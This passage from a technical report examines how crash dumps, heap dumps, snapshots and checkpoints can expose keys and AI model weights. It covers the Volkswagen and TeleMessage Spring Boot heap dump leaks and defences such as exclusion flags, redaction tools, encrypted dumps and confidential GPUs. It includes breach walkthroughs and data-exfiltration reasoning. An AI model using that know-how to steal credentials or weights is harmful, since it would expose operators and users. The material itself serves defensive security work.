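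Stable Ubuntu releases use a separate service called whoopsie, which first sends a small report. Ubuntu's server can then request the core dump, according to a user's complaint in Launchpad's *make it clearer that crash files may contain private data*. The user considered the upload a risk even over HTTPS, and wanted the computer to extract the useful parts locally and not send the dump.

The server gives each crash a signature based on where in the code the program failed, and it normally doesn't request another core dump for a signature it already has. Murray, in *Need a method to ask for a core file*, complained that this held even when the server had failed to analyze the first dump. As a result, thousands of computers can have the same crash while only one or a few send their memory, most likely those that run into the bug when it is new.

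Fedora separates the small report from the dump more clearly. ABRT can send "microreports" automatically, while a core dump goes to Fedora's debugging server only when the user asks for help with it, according to Fedora's *Retrace SOP*. The server does what would otherwise require the user to download large debugging files:

1. The user's computer uploads the core dump.
2. The server installs the same versions of the software, along with their debugging information.
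3. It works out which functions the program was running and returns their names.
4. It deletes the core dump and keeps the results, which the user can open with a task number and password.
5. After 24 hours without activity, it deletes the results as well.

Few other routes have such a short limit, but while the job runs, the dump is on a machine that other people administer. Fedora assures users that its administrators aren't trying to get private data from dumps, but this promise doesn't technically prevent them from doing so.

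A crash report can contain secrets even without the core dump. ABRT's documentation describes its short, machine-readable backtrace as free of private data, but the full problem record also includes the program's command line and environment variables. Operators often use environment variables to pass passwords and access keys to server programs.

### Support cases

Customers send other dumps to vendors or support staff when they want help. According to Red Hat, ABRT can send crash data to the company's support service or its Bugzilla bug tracker, or transfer it by FTP, SCP or email. Under Microsoft's support instructions, customers run a diagnostic script that packs its results into a zip file, which they can then upload to a Microsoft workspace. That file contains traces and may not include a memory image, but an engineer may also need a dump for a difficult crash.

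The person who sends the dump is often trying to end an outage and has no easy way to check what it contains. The cautious course is to assume that the vendor now has every secret the program was using, and to replace the keys and passwords as soon as the dump is sent. This requires knowing which secrets the program was using. For a kernel crash dump, they could include the disk's encryption key, which the customer can replace only by re-encrypting the disk.

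A company can't replace model weights in this way. It can train a new model, but the old one still works for whoever has it. This matters for bug reports to GPU makers, because a GPU core dump includes weights by default. A developer can send a lightweight core dump first.

### Heap dumps and the Spring Boot endpoint

A Java virtual machine keeps track of the objects a Java program creates, and a heap dump records those objects with their contents and the links between them. If the program connects to a database, the password is probably in one of them as readable text. AI software usually puts model weights in memory that Java doesn't manage, which the dump normally leaves out, so heap dumps are far more likely to expose keys and passwords than weights.

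Spring Boot, a widely used framework for Java web applications, has a monitoring component called Actuator that can make a heap dump on request. Spring's *Heap Dump (heapdump)* explains how to retrieve the dump by sending an ordinary web request to `/actuator/heapdump` and saving the response. A developer can use this to investigate a memory leak on a running server without logging in to it, but if the address is open to the internet, anyone can download the dump.

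By default, Spring exposes only a basic health check over the web, and it warns developers to protect any other endpoint they add. If the application includes Spring's security component, Spring Boot automatically restricts the other endpoints, but it stops doing so once a developer writes custom access rules. A developer who exposes every endpoint for convenience and forgets to cover the memory-dump endpoint in those rules can publish the program's memory.

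Spring Boot 3.5 made this mistake harder to make. Developers now have to both expose the heap dump endpoint and separately allow access to it, according to luvstudy's Korean summary of the release notes. But a flaw in versions 4.0.0 to 4.0.5 could leave all endpoints of some applications without a login, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-40976*. Even on those applications, the heap dump should have stayed closed unless a developer had allowed access to it. In July 2026, thenote.app's *Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans* reported that attackers were still looking for open heap dump endpoints.

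### Volkswagen, 2024

An open heap dump endpoint exposed data on about 800,000 electric cars made by the Volkswagen group. An anonymous whistleblower found the data and told the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Two speakers at the club's congress in December 2024, Flüpke and Kreil, in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), described the route, which used standard tools throughout:

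1. One tool listed the web servers belonging to Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary.
2. Another tried common addresses on those servers and found `/actuator/heapdump`.
3. A program called `strings`, which prints any readable text in a file, revealed credentials in the dump.
4. Volkswagen's identity service accepted some of these credentials and issued access tokens in return.

According to Steevens's *Comment on the VW data breach*, the dump also contained keys to Cariad's storage on Amazon's cloud. Together, the credentials gave access to more than 15 million vehicle registration records, details of over 600,000 users, and 9.5 TB of status messages from cars. The messages included locations precise to about 10 cm for 468,721 cars and to about 10 km for another 338,636. The more precise locations were enough to show where drivers lived, worked and took their children to school.

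A few lines of credentials in the dump were enough to give access to this data, which sat in a separate store far larger than any server's memory. Volkswagen told Der Spiegel that access had required a very complex, multi-stage process, but that description is hard to reconcile with the four steps above.

The club notified Cariad on 26 November 2024, according to Techzine. Cariad responded within hours, closed the gap and had seen no sign that anyone outside the club had used the data, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. But Flüpke and Kreil reported that Volkswagen forgot to deactivate one of the compromised passwords. Even after the endpoint is closed to new dumps, any credential in an old one works until its owner revokes it.

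### TeleMessage, 2025

In the TeleMessage breach, the dumps themselves contained the valuable data. TeleMessage sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps that archived users' messages, mainly for organisations that have to retain records. The company became well known when a photograph from a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025 showed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using its version of Signal. Within days a hacker had broken in, as 404 Media first reported in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*.

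*How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (Lee, 2025) reports that the hacker needed about 15 to 20 minutes to breach TeleMessage. A tool that tries likely web addresses found `/management/heapdump` on the company's archive server. Anyone who opened that address could download a heap dump of roughly 150 MB without logging in. *CVE-2025-48927 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to how TeleMessage had configured Spring Boot.

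Each dump captures a single moment, but the endpoint made a new one for every request. Distributed Denial of Secrets later released 2,729 of them, totaling 410 GB, to journalists and researchers. All came from 4 May, so they were about half a minute apart on average if the hacker collected them throughout the day. Lee (2025) stresses in *We are currently clean on OPSEC* that the dumps contain only what happened to be in memory that day, not a copy of the archive. Their contents included readable chat messages and records of who had written to whom.

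To avoid missing anything, Lee wrote a program to extract every complete JSON object from every dump. Reuters identified more than 60 US government users in the material (*Exclusive-Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole data*, 2025). TeleMessage's owner, Smarsh, suspended all TeleMessage services, according to SecurityWeek. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the heap dump flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

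TeleMessage had promised end-to-end encryption in its marketing, meaning that only the people in a conversation can read it. But its archive server held messages in plaintext, so every image of the server's memory did too. Lee (2025), in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*, cites the messages in the dumps as proof that the promise was false.

### How far size protects model weights

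Neither leak involved model weights, and the dumps in both were easy to move. At 100 megabits per second, a 150 MB heap dump takes 12 seconds to upload, but the 140 GB of weights in the earlier examples would take more than three hours.

Automatic crash reporting handles large files badly, which gives model weights some accidental protection. A CentOS configuration file for ABRT limits the total size of stored crashes to 5,000 MiB, or about 5.2 GB. The example inference server's 3 GB core dump, which contains keys but few weights, would fit within that limit, but the 38 GB dump, which contains a quarter of the model, would not. The dumps that Windows sends under its stricter policy are also too small to hold a large model.

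This protection is much weaker once someone decides to move the file. An engineer whose dump is too big for a support form can put it in cloud storage and send a link, and the weights are then only as safe as the link. A patient thief can also take a large amount of data gradually. The TeleMessage dumps total almost three times the size of the example model, and they left through an ordinary web server in pieces of 130 to 291 MB.

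A thief may not need an image of the weights. If a dump of a few hundred megabytes contains the credentials that an inference server uses to download its weights, the thief can fetch the original files from a service designed to deliver large files quickly. Volkswagen's heap dump gave access to 9.5 TB of data in a similar way.

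## Keeping secrets out of the image

A defence has less to do if it acts earlier. If a key never enters main memory, there is nothing to erase, but a scanner that examines a finished dump has to find every copy of the key.

### Hardware modules for signing keys

A hardware security module keeps the private key and makes the signatures itself. To sign a login token, the server sends the module a hash (a fixed-length summary) of the token, and the module returns a signature. The key never enters the server's memory, so no dump, snapshot or checkpoint of that server can contain it.

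The server still needs a password or certificate to use the module, and that credential will be in the server's memory. A thief who finds it in a dump can't take the signing key, but can request signatures while connected to the module, until the operator changes the credential.

A module can't protect weights this way, because running a model involves far more data than signing does. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in most designs the processor reads every weight for each token. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples requires reading 140 GB per token, although one reading can serve many users' requests at once. A PCIe 5.0 link, a common way to connect a device to a server, carries at most about 64 GB per second, so sending the weights out of the module would take more than two seconds each time. To run the model inside the module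 instead, the module would need the memory and processing power of several GPUs. A module can hold the key to an encrypted weight file, but it has to release either that key or the decrypted weights before the server can run the model.

### Erasing secrets after use

A program needs the key to an encrypted weight file only while it loads the model. Decrypting 140 GB at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, after which the program can wipe the key and run for weeks without it. A core dump made after the wipe would not help an attacker decrypt a stolen copy of the file, which was the main danger of the 3 GB dump described earlier.

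Wiping works against every kind of memory image, provided the program wipes every copy. Programmers have to use a function that the compiler won't remove, such as `explicit_bzero` on Linux and the BSDs or `SecureZeroMemory` on Windows. Wiping is harder in Python and Java because a program normally can't overwrite a text string, and Java's garbage collector can move an object and leave the old copy behind.

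Linux also has a startup option, `init_on_free`, which makes the kernel clear pages as soon as a program returns them. This would remove the copy of the weights that NVIDIA's driver can leave in free memory after a GPU checkpoint. The option doesn't clear memory that a program has finished with but kept for later use. No kind of wiping helps with a signing key or a set of weights that the server uses all day.

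### Turning dumps off

Operators have to turn off each kind of memory image separately. A program can block its own core dumps by setting its dumpable flag to 0, as OpenSSH's key agent does. This also stops other ordinary programs under the same account from inspecting its memory, but it doesn't prevent a kernel crash dump or a hypervisor from capturing that memory.

An administrator could easily miss a crash capture. EVE's *QEMU / guest crash debugging* describes two kinds in EVE, an operating system that runs virtual machines on devices outside data centres, and both are on by default. One saves the memory of the QEMU program if it crashes. The other saves the guest's memory if the guest runs into an internal error while QEMU is still working, so that memory may end up in a file on the host even if the guest's owner has disabled every dump inside the guest.

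### Marking memory to leave out

Developers can leave dumps enabled and exclude only the memory that holds secrets. On Linux, a program does this by calling `madvise` with the option `MADV_DONTDUMP`, which overrides the process's core dump filter. The option applies to whole pages, so a 32-byte key should have a page to itself, or the dump will also omit any other data on that page.

Excluding marked memory from core dumps is one of the easiest defences for an inference server. In the earlier example, a process that kept its 35 GB of weights in a private buffer produced a 38 GB core dump. If the developers mark that buffer, the dump shrinks to 3 GB, and engineers lose data that they rarely need to explain a crash. Keys are harder to protect because the program has to place them in marked memory from the start. The cryptographic library OpenSSL has a special heap for this purpose, but the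 application must turn it on. Locking a key in memory prevents the system from moving it to swap space, but the locked page still goes into a core dump.

FreeBSD's equivalent is `MADV_NOCORE`, and OpenBSD's is a mapping option called `MAP_CONCEAL`. On Windows, a program can call `WerRegisterExcludedMemoryBlock` to leave a block of memory out of error reports. Microsoft intended this mainly for large data that doesn't help with debugging, such as game textures. It applies only to reports made by Windows Error Reporting, so other dump tools may still include the block.

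Even on Linux, `MADV_DONTDUMP` is only a request. The gdb debugger follows it by default when making a core dump, but has a setting to include the marked memory anyway. Linux 5.14 introduced a stronger measure, `memfd_secret`, which removes the pages from the kernel's map of memory. Other programs can't read them, even with a debugger, and the kernel blocks hibernation while any program is using them. Attackers who control the kernel could still reach the memory, but with more work.

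`memfd_secret` suits keys much better than weights. Its memory counts towards the limit on how much a program may lock. GPUs also usually load a model by fetching it directly from memory, and devices normally can't do that with this memory.

The table shows which kinds of image respect each measure:

| Measure | Core dump | Kernel crash dump | Virtual machine snapshot or migration | Process checkpoint |
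|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key stays in a hardware module | Key absent | Key absent | Key absent | Key absent |
| Program wipes the secret | Absent once wiped | Absent once wiped | Absent once wiped, but a migration may already have sent it | Absent once wiped |
| Dumpable flag set to 0 | No dump | No effect | No effect | No effect if CRIU runs as root |
| `MADV_DONTDUMP` | Left out | No effect | No effect | No effect |
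| `memfd_secret` | Left out | Depends on the filter level | No effect | Copying should fail |

The guest's kernel doesn't pass a program's memory markings on to the hypervisor. A kernel crash dump may still omit marked memory, but only because the default filter level removes user data. GPU memory needs its own dump settings.

QEMU can also mark all of a guest's memory from outside the guest. The host's kernel treats that memory as part of the QEMU process, so the marking keeps it out of the dump if QEMU crashes. QEMU includes guest memory in its dumps by default, but libvirt normally turns this off.

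### Redaction by marking secrets in the source code

Exclusion requires developers to put each secret in the right place. Broadwell, Harren and Sastry (2003), in *Scrash*, tried to automate this for programs written in C:

1. The developer labels some variables as sensitive, or labels every input from functions that read user data.
2. An analysis tool follows assignments through the source code and labels every other variable that the data might reach.
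3. Scrash rewrites the program so that all labelled variables are in a separate region of memory, including those that would normally be on the stack.
4. After a crash, a cleaning program finds that region in the core dump and overwrites it with the letter X.

The researchers crashed the OpenSSH client after typing the password "abracadabra". The original program's core dump had the password on the stack. The rewritten program's dump had the password in the separate region, and the cleaner removed it.

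Copying a 100 MB file over SSH took 6% longer with the rewritten program. With an earlier design, which requested new memory each time a function had sensitive variables, it took 33% longer. In a worst-case test with hundreds of millions of calls to tiny functions, the slowdowns were 22% and 373%, respectively.

The automatic labelling could also cause data useful for debugging to be erased. It marked 59% of the SSH client's stack variables as possibly sensitive, and 97.8% of the client's requests for heap memory went to the region that the cleaner erases, compared with 26.8% for a Palm organiser program. Broadwell and colleagues argued that the SSH client's remaining data, about the state of the connection, was more useful for debugging than the contents of the messages. This seems fair for a program that mostly passes messages along, but less so for one whose bugs depend on the data it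 is processing.

Scrash also depended on how programmers had written their code. The SSH client requested all its heap memory through one of its own functions, so Scrash would have had to treat either all of that memory as sensitive or none of it. The researchers replaced the function by hand and made 33 other lines of changes before Scrash would accept the program.

### Copies that redaction misses

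Scrash could not rewrite precompiled libraries. A library function that copies text may briefly keep a character of a password on the ordinary stack, which Scrash doesn't clean. The researchers suggested recompiling the libraries but had not done so. Any tool that removes secrets from known places can also miss copies elsewhere. Chow and colleagues found passwords in keyboard queues and other buffers that the program handling the password doesn't control.

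Freed memory causes a similar problem. When Scrash's separate region shrank, the memory it released could still contain secrets, so the allocator had to overwrite it first. Without this step, a redaction tool would clean the current region but miss the old contents next to it.

A core dump saves the processor registers of every thread so that a debugger can show where each one stopped. Registers are easy to forget because they aren't in memory. Programs that use the processor's AES instructions commonly load the round keys into registers, and for a 16-byte key the first round key is the key itself. If one thread crashes while another is encrypting, the dump can contain the whole key in a single register, even if the program has excluded every page that holds it.

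A tool also has to recognise secrets in other forms. An RSA private key is usually stored as several numbers, including two primes. Anyone with the public key and either prime can reconstruct the private key, so it is still recoverable if redaction removes the other numbers but leaves one prime.

### Keeping only what debugging needs

*Desensitization* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite approach. Its tool keeps the data that common debugging methods use and replaces everything else with zeros, without looking for secrets. It keeps all pointers (values that are addresses in the program's memory), the heap's own records of which blocks are in use, and data that looks like the remains of an attack.

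The researchers tested the tool on 13,390 crash reports from 86 known bugs and simulated attacks, in programs that included Firefox and the PHP interpreter. On average it removed 80.9% of the non-zero bytes from core dumps and 49.0% from minidumps. It processed each report in less than 15 seconds. Mozilla's crash analysis system sorted the original and cleaned Firefox reports into the same group, which suggests the cleaned reports still identified the bug.

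These percentages don't measure how many secrets were left, since much of what the tool removed was harmless. But the method seems to remove random keys well. In a 64-bit program using 64 GiB of memory, the tool would mistake an 8-byte piece of a key for a pointer and keep it only if the piece happened to match one of 2^36 valid addresses out of 2^64 possible values, a chance of about 1 in 268 million. The tool should also remove most model weights, because few groups of weights look like valid addresses. The part of the tool that looks for attackers' code uses rougher rules and could keep some private data by mistake.

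The method needs no labels and works on programs whose source code isn't available, which makes it more practical than Scrash. But it also removes text and numbers that an engineer might need. If a server crashes only when a user types a particular character, the report would show where the server failed but might omit the character.

As of 2020, Ding and colleagues knew of no proposal for cleaning crash reports that was in everyday use. Later research hasn't obviously changed this. *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling* (2021) reviews designs in which programs put secrets in a special area that the system wipes before writing the crash file, much like Scrash without the automatic analysis. *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also uses source code to decide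 what to remove, but concentrates on logs and traces. These are simpler to redact because a programmer chose each item in them, whereas a dump contains whatever was in memory.

### Scanning the finished file

Credential scanners usually match known patterns, such as the line "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY" or the letters AKIA at the start of a common type of Amazon access key. They usually also measure entropy and flag strings of letters and digits that look too random to be words. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, originally flagged strings of more than 20 characters if their entropy was above 4.5 bits per character for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) or 3 bits for hexadecimal.

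Pattern matching finds secrets in dumps. *Crashing Privacy*, a study of six years of leaked crash reports from a web browser, found more than 20,000 session and token identifiers, 600 passwords and 9,000 email addresses. The collection had about 2.5 million reports, according to Ding and colleagues, so roughly one report in 4,200 would contain a password if each password appeared in a separate report. The true number of passwords may be higher, since a password can be almost any text and patterns may miss some.

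Scanners made for source code are poorly suited to memory images, for several reasons:

- The chance that all 32 bytes of a random binary key are printable characters is about 1 in 60 trillion, so a scanner that reads only text will practically never see one.
- Windows programs often store text with two bytes per character. A pattern written for one byte per character doesn't match it.
- Kernel dumps and virtual machine snapshots store physical pages, which may not be in the order that the program saw them. An RSA key in text form takes about 1,700 bytes, so it has roughly a 40% chance of crossing a page boundary, and its two halves may be far apart in the file.
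- systemd and makedumpfile usually compress dumps, so the scanner has to unpack them first.

A scanner could use the methods that find AES and RSA keys in binary form, but this would take more computing time. A clean result would still show only that the file contained no secret the scanner could recognise.

Credential scanners are not designed to recognise model weights, which are long runs of numbers. But the company that owns the model knows those numbers, so it could take a few short sequences from each layer and search every outgoing dump for them. The scanner would then hold too little of the model to be worth stealing. The search would work only on unpacked files in the number format that the server uses. A limit on the size of files leaving the servers would also catch large models, but not keys.

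### What engineers lose

Broadwell and colleagues described a complete core dump as the most useful to a developer and an empty one as the safest for the user. But switching dumps off can harm security, because a crash may be a failed attack. Ding's group gives the example of a program that crashes because an intruder got one memory address wrong. The intruder's code is still in memory, and a dump would let developers see which bug the attack used and how serious it was. Without the dump, the operator might restart the program and give the intruder another try.

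ClickHouse, a database company, chose to collect dumps and limit the exposure of any secrets in them. Its *How to opt out of crash report collection* announced that its cloud service would begin collecting crash reports on 27 February 2026, and warned that they may contain encryption keys, login details and customers' queries. The reports stay in the same region as the customer's database, and ClickHouse deletes them when it no longer needs them for debugging. Customers are included unless they opt out, except for services that must meet American health privacy rules or the payment card industry's standard, and those that run in a customer's own cloud account. The exclusions suggest that ClickHouse doesn't consider its protections sufficient for the most heavily regulated data, or at least that its customers' auditors might not.

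Apple made the opposite choice for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* forbids the servers to keep users' data after answering a request, even for debugging. According to Apple's description, quoted by Gruber (2024), the servers have no remote command line, no interactive debugger and no way to switch on Developer Mode. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave them. A raw memory image is not among these, so it should stay on the server, although Apple could allow a short crash report with a fixed list of fields. The rules are meant to protect users' requests, but they would also keep keys and model weights on the servers.

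Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* includes the code of the program that filters outgoing logs, and outsiders can run the server software in a virtual environment. But published code doesn't prove what the real servers do. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that the servers accepted access tokens with an invalid signature, although the published code includes a check for this. They also noted that researchers can't compile the code themselves and confirm that the result matches Apple's program. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation and left the checks as they were. Dittmar and colleagues did not test crash handling.

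AI laboratories have published little about how they handle dumps from the servers that run their models. The closest guidance seems to be NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, which covers confidential servers where one company owns the model and another runs the machines. Although it doesn't mention dumps, it lets operators see health, capacity and error data but not weights, keys or users' prompts. The model's owner is responsible for keeping secrets out of debug traces. In an emergency, the operator may restart or replace the virtual machine but gets no interactive access to it and no unencrypted keys. Under these rules, an engineer who needs a full memory image would have to reproduce the fault on a test machine.

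## Encrypting the image or the memory behind it

If engineers need a complete dump, the operator can't remove the secrets from it but can encrypt the file. Confidential computing makes any image the host takes unreadable from the start.

### Saving a kernel dump to an encrypted disk

*Support kdump with LUKS encryption by reusing LUKS volume keys* (Xu, 2025) describes two obstacles to saving a kernel crash dump in the obvious place, a disk that Linux already encrypts.

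The capture kernel first has to unlock the disk. LUKS, the standard disk encryption on Linux, normally requires a passphrase at startup, and nobody may be at the console when a server crashes. Some machines instead get the key from a TPM, a security chip that releases keys only under conditions set in advance. In a confidential virtual machine, those conditions may prevent the capture kernel from getting the key. The owner can't safely type the passphrase either, because the host controls the virtual keyboard.

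The second obstacle is memory. LUKS derives a key from the passphrase with Argon2, a function that uses a lot of memory to make passphrases harder to guess. The memory for this has to be reserved for the capture kernel in advance, and the machine can't use it for anything else, even if it never crashes. Fedora reserves 256 MB on machines with 4 to 64 GB of RAM, but Xu puts the requirement with LUKS at about 1,300 MB. Red Hat's *Running kdump on systems with encrypted disk* gives a milder example, a recommended reservation of 652 MB, of which LUKS accounts for 512 MB.

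Xu's solution is for the running kernel to pass on the volume key, which encrypts the data on the disk. A capture kernel that already has this key needs neither the passphrase nor Argon2:

1. At boot, systemd unlocks the disk and puts a copy of the volume key in a kernel keyring, where it expires after a set time.
2. The program that sets up kdump lists the keys that the capture kernel will need.
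3. When that program loads the capture kernel, the running kernel copies those keys into the reserved memory.
4. After a crash, the capture kernel takes the keys from reserved memory and unlocks the disk.
5. It writes the dump, and the machine restarts.

The expiry time applies only to the copy in the keyring. The other copy has to stay in reserved memory in case of a crash, as Xu (2025) acknowledges in *crash_dump*. The running kernel puts that copy at a random position and marks the page as absent, so ordinary reads of it fail.

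These measures help against accidents and simple searches, but not against an attacker who controls the kernel. In Debian's *crash_dump_dm_crypt.c*, from the Linux 6.16 source code, the kernel itself lifts the protection to copy the keys back out, so that it can reuse them after someone adds memory or processors to a running machine.

The extra risk is fairly small. The dump should leave out the reserved memory, and it probably includes the kernel's ordinary copy of the key anyway. The encrypted disk then holds a file containing the disk's own key, which does no harm until someone copies the file elsewhere.

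The feature first worked only on x86 processors. *kdump* (Xu, 2026) extends it to ARM64 and PowerPC. To tell the capture kernel where the randomly placed keys are, the running kernel now puts their address in the device tree, a description of the hardware that Linux reads at startup. The capture kernel deletes the entry after reading it so that ordinary programs never see it. A reviewer noticed that if loading the keys failed, the kernel could later free the same key buffer twice, which can corrupt memory. The code under review also freed the buffer without wiping it.

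Linus Torvalds merged the extension on 17 April 2026, according to *Changes in crash_dump_dm_crypt.c*. NVIDIA's Grace processors use ARM64, so AI servers built on them could benefit, but only if their kernel includes the feature, which is off by default.

On Windows, the crashing system writes its own dump, so it doesn't need to pass on a key. If BitLocker protects the disk, a filter encrypts the dump before it is written, according to NIST's *BitLocker Dump Filter*.

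### Encrypting a dump to a public key

When a dump is stored on an encrypted disk, administrators of the running machine can still read it, and a copy sent to another server is plaintext. FreeBSD and Windows Server can encrypt the kernel dump itself to a public key. The private key stays on another machine, so the crashed machine can't decrypt its own dump.

According to FreeBSD's *DUMPON(8)*, the tool generates a random symmetric key when an administrator sets up dumps, and encrypts a copy of it with the public key. After a crash, the kernel encrypts the dump with the symmetric key and saves the encrypted copy of the key with it. To read the dump, an engineer uses the private key to recover the symmetric key, then decrypts the dump with that key.

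The symmetric key is in kernel memory before the crash (Witaszczyk, 2016, *History log of /freebsd/sbin/decryptcore/decryptcore.8*). An intruder who controlled the kernel at that point could save the key and decrypt a later dump, but could also read the machine's memory directly. The encryption is much more useful against someone who breaks in after the restart or finds the dump in a backup.

FreeBSD warns that the scheme doesn't show whether a dump is intact or where it came from. Anyone with the public key could forge a dump, which matters if investigators want to use a dump as evidence.

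Windows generates a new symmetric key for every dump, including live dumps, according to Microsoft's *About dump encryption*. Microsoft uses dump encryption in its "guarded fabric", a setup for hosts that run shielded virtual machines. Administrators have to turn off Windows Error Reporting, which can't read encrypted dumps. If Windows can't start the encryption, for instance because the public key is the wrong size, it disables dumps. This is safer for secrets than the script on Debian and Ubuntu that copies all of memory when filtering fails, but an administrator may not discover the problem until a crash leaves no dump.

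| | Encrypted disk on Linux | Public key on FreeBSD | Public key on Windows Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the dump after a restart | Root on that machine | Whoever has the private key | Whoever has the private key |
| A copy sent elsewhere | Plaintext | Still encrypted | Still encrypted |
| Analysis on the crashed machine | Possible | Only with the private key | Only with the private key |
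| If the private key is lost | Doesn't apply | The dump is useless | The dump is useless |

An engineer still has to decrypt the dump somewhere to debug it. In Microsoft's 2023 account of the Storm-0558 theft, which it has since partly withdrawn, the stolen key leaked from a debugging environment. Public-key encryption would have helped prevent a theft of that kind only if engineers had kept the private decryption key, and debugged the dump, inside the production environment.

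### Encrypting process checkpoints

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes don't encrypt checkpoints by default. *Towards Efficient End-to-End Encryption for Container Checkpointing Systems* (Stoyanov, Reber and colleagues, 2024) discusses two workarounds. An operator can encrypt the files after CRIU has written them, but the plaintext stays in storage until the encryption is done. CRIU can also stream the checkpoint to an encryption program, but an attacker with access to the file system could replace the socket that connects the two and intercept the data. Both methods slow down incremental checkpoints, because the tools have to decrypt old data to find what has changed.

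Their own system, CRIUsec, encrypts checkpoints inside CRIU. It generates a random key for the checkpoint, encrypts that key with a public key and stores the encrypted key with the other checkpoint files. Whoever restores the checkpoint needs the private key. CRIUsec encrypts each memory page separately without changing its size, so CRIU can still remove or replace individual pages. It also computes a keyed checksum from the pages and their addresses to detect tampering.

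Stoyanov and colleagues compared CRIUsec with three general encryption programs, OpenSSL, GnuPG and age:

| Type of program | CRIUsec's speed relative to the other tools |
|---|---|
| Uses a lot of memory | 1.57 times as fast on average, up to 2.6 times |
| Runs many computing tasks | Up to 2.82 times as fast |
| Web server with many simultaneous requests | Up to 100 times as fast as GnuPG, the slowest |

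The web server benefited most because its checkpoint consisted of many small files, which the other tools handled poorly. These comparisons don't measure the slowdown from encryption relative to unencrypted CRIU, which the paper shows only in charts. The paper also acknowledges that encrypting during the checkpoint can lengthen the pause.

The pause could matter for a large model. The example inference server's checkpoint was 292 GB without its KV cache. If CRIU encrypted it in a single stream at 2 GB per second, encryption alone would take nearly two and a half minutes. The researchers didn't test GPU programs, but NVIDIA's driver normally copies GPU memory into main memory first, so CRIUsec should encrypt it along with the other pages. AMD's plugin writes separate files, which might need their own encryption.

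CRIU's developers don't appear to have adopted this design. *Add support for encrypted images* was still a request for comments in November 2025. A reviewer had objected to the way it used RSA to protect the random key, because a draft standard rules that method out for new software. In August 2026, CRIU's manual still listed no encryption option for the dump command.

*Enabling secure container checkpointing for distributed model training* (Stoyanov, 2025) extends encrypted checkpoints to training jobs that run in several containers. In a later talk, Stoyanov (2025) proposed compressing memory pages inside CRIU, partly to make encryption efficient. The pages need to be compressed before they are encrypted because encrypted data hardly compresses at all.

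### What the host can copy from a confidential virtual machine

All these methods start with plaintext memory, so they can't protect a virtual machine from the host it runs on. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are designed to do that. The guest marks most of its memory as private, and the processor encrypts those pages with a key that the host's software can't get. The guest has to leave some pages shared so that it can exchange data with its virtual disks and network cards, which the host runs.

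With SEV-SNP, a dump or snapshot made by the host normally contains ciphertext in place of the private pages. Some newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext as well. With TDX, host software that tries to read a private page normally gets zeros or an error, and the virtualisation software may leave such pages out of its address space. Both designs also protect the guest's processor registers, which can contain keys.

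An ordinary snapshot made this way can't be used to restore the virtual machine. The encryption depends on each page's physical address and on a key that the processor discards when the machine stops, so the host can't load the old ciphertext into a new virtual machine.

The host can still read the shared pages, so a guest exposes any disk and network traffic it doesn't encrypt itself. The inference server's weights would be unreadable in the private pages, but if its GPUs were not also in a confidential mode, the guest would have to send them the weights through shared memory. A host dump taken while the model was loading could contain parts of the weights.

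Both designs also have a debug setting that lets the host read private memory through the processor's own functions. An owner can check whether this setting is on through attestation, in which the processor signs a report of how the virtual machine was set up. The owner should do this before sending the machine a key or a model.

### Migrating memory that the host can't read

Ordinary live migration relies on the hypervisor reading the guest's pages. For a confidential guest, trusted components on both hosts have to encrypt and decrypt the pages instead. Intel's design for TDX works roughly as follows:

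1. Each host runs a small trusted virtual machine that handles migration. The two check each other's attestation and agree on a session key.
2. On the first host, Intel's TDX module, which manages confidential guests separately from the hypervisor, encrypts private pages with the session key.
3. The hypervisor sends the encrypted pages over the network, and sends pages again if they change.
4. The TDX module on the second host checks and decrypts the pages, and the processor stores them in memory under a new key.
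5. The modules transfer the remaining processor state and make sure that only one copy of the guest continues.

AMD gives a similar role to a "migration agent" that the guest's owner approves, and the processor's security firmware encrypts the pages for transfer. In both designs, administrators of either host see only ciphertext, unlike in an ordinary encrypted migration.

Hypervisor and cloud support has lagged behind the designs. Operators often have to shut down a confidential machine for maintenance and restart it, and an inference server must then reload its weights.

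Saving a confidential guest to a file is harder to secure than moving it once. A malicious host could restore the same old state repeatedly, for instance to reset the guest's count of failed password attempts. A safe design would need to encrypt the saved state and reject old copies.

### Confidential GPUs

In the confidential mode that NVIDIA introduced with the H100, the GPU blocks the host from most GPU memory and accepts work only from the guest it is assigned to. The H100 doesn't encrypt this memory, which is in the same package as the processor, so the protection depends on blocking access. When the guest gives up the GPU, the GPU clears its memory before another guest can use it.

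Data sent to the GPU passes through shared memory, where the host could copy it, so NVIDIA's driver in the guest encrypts it first. The main drawback is slower copying. If encrypted transfers ran at 4 GB per second instead of 50, copying 140 GB of weights would take 35 seconds instead of about 3. After that, the weights stay on the GPU, and the prompts and answers still being transferred are small by comparison.

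Debugging tools are a problem because they are built to look inside the GPU. NVIDIA's normal confidential mode turns off the performance counters that profiling tools use, because the counters could reveal something about the data. A separate developer mode relaxes the protections so that the tools work, which makes it unsuitable for secret models.

The host can't use NVIDIA's driver feature to checkpoint the guest's GPU, because the driver runs inside the guest. But if the driver lets the guest make a GPU checkpoint or core dump in this mode, the driver decrypts the data as it arrives from the GPU, and the guest writes the weights in plaintext to whatever disk it has chosen.

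### Attacks on confidential computing

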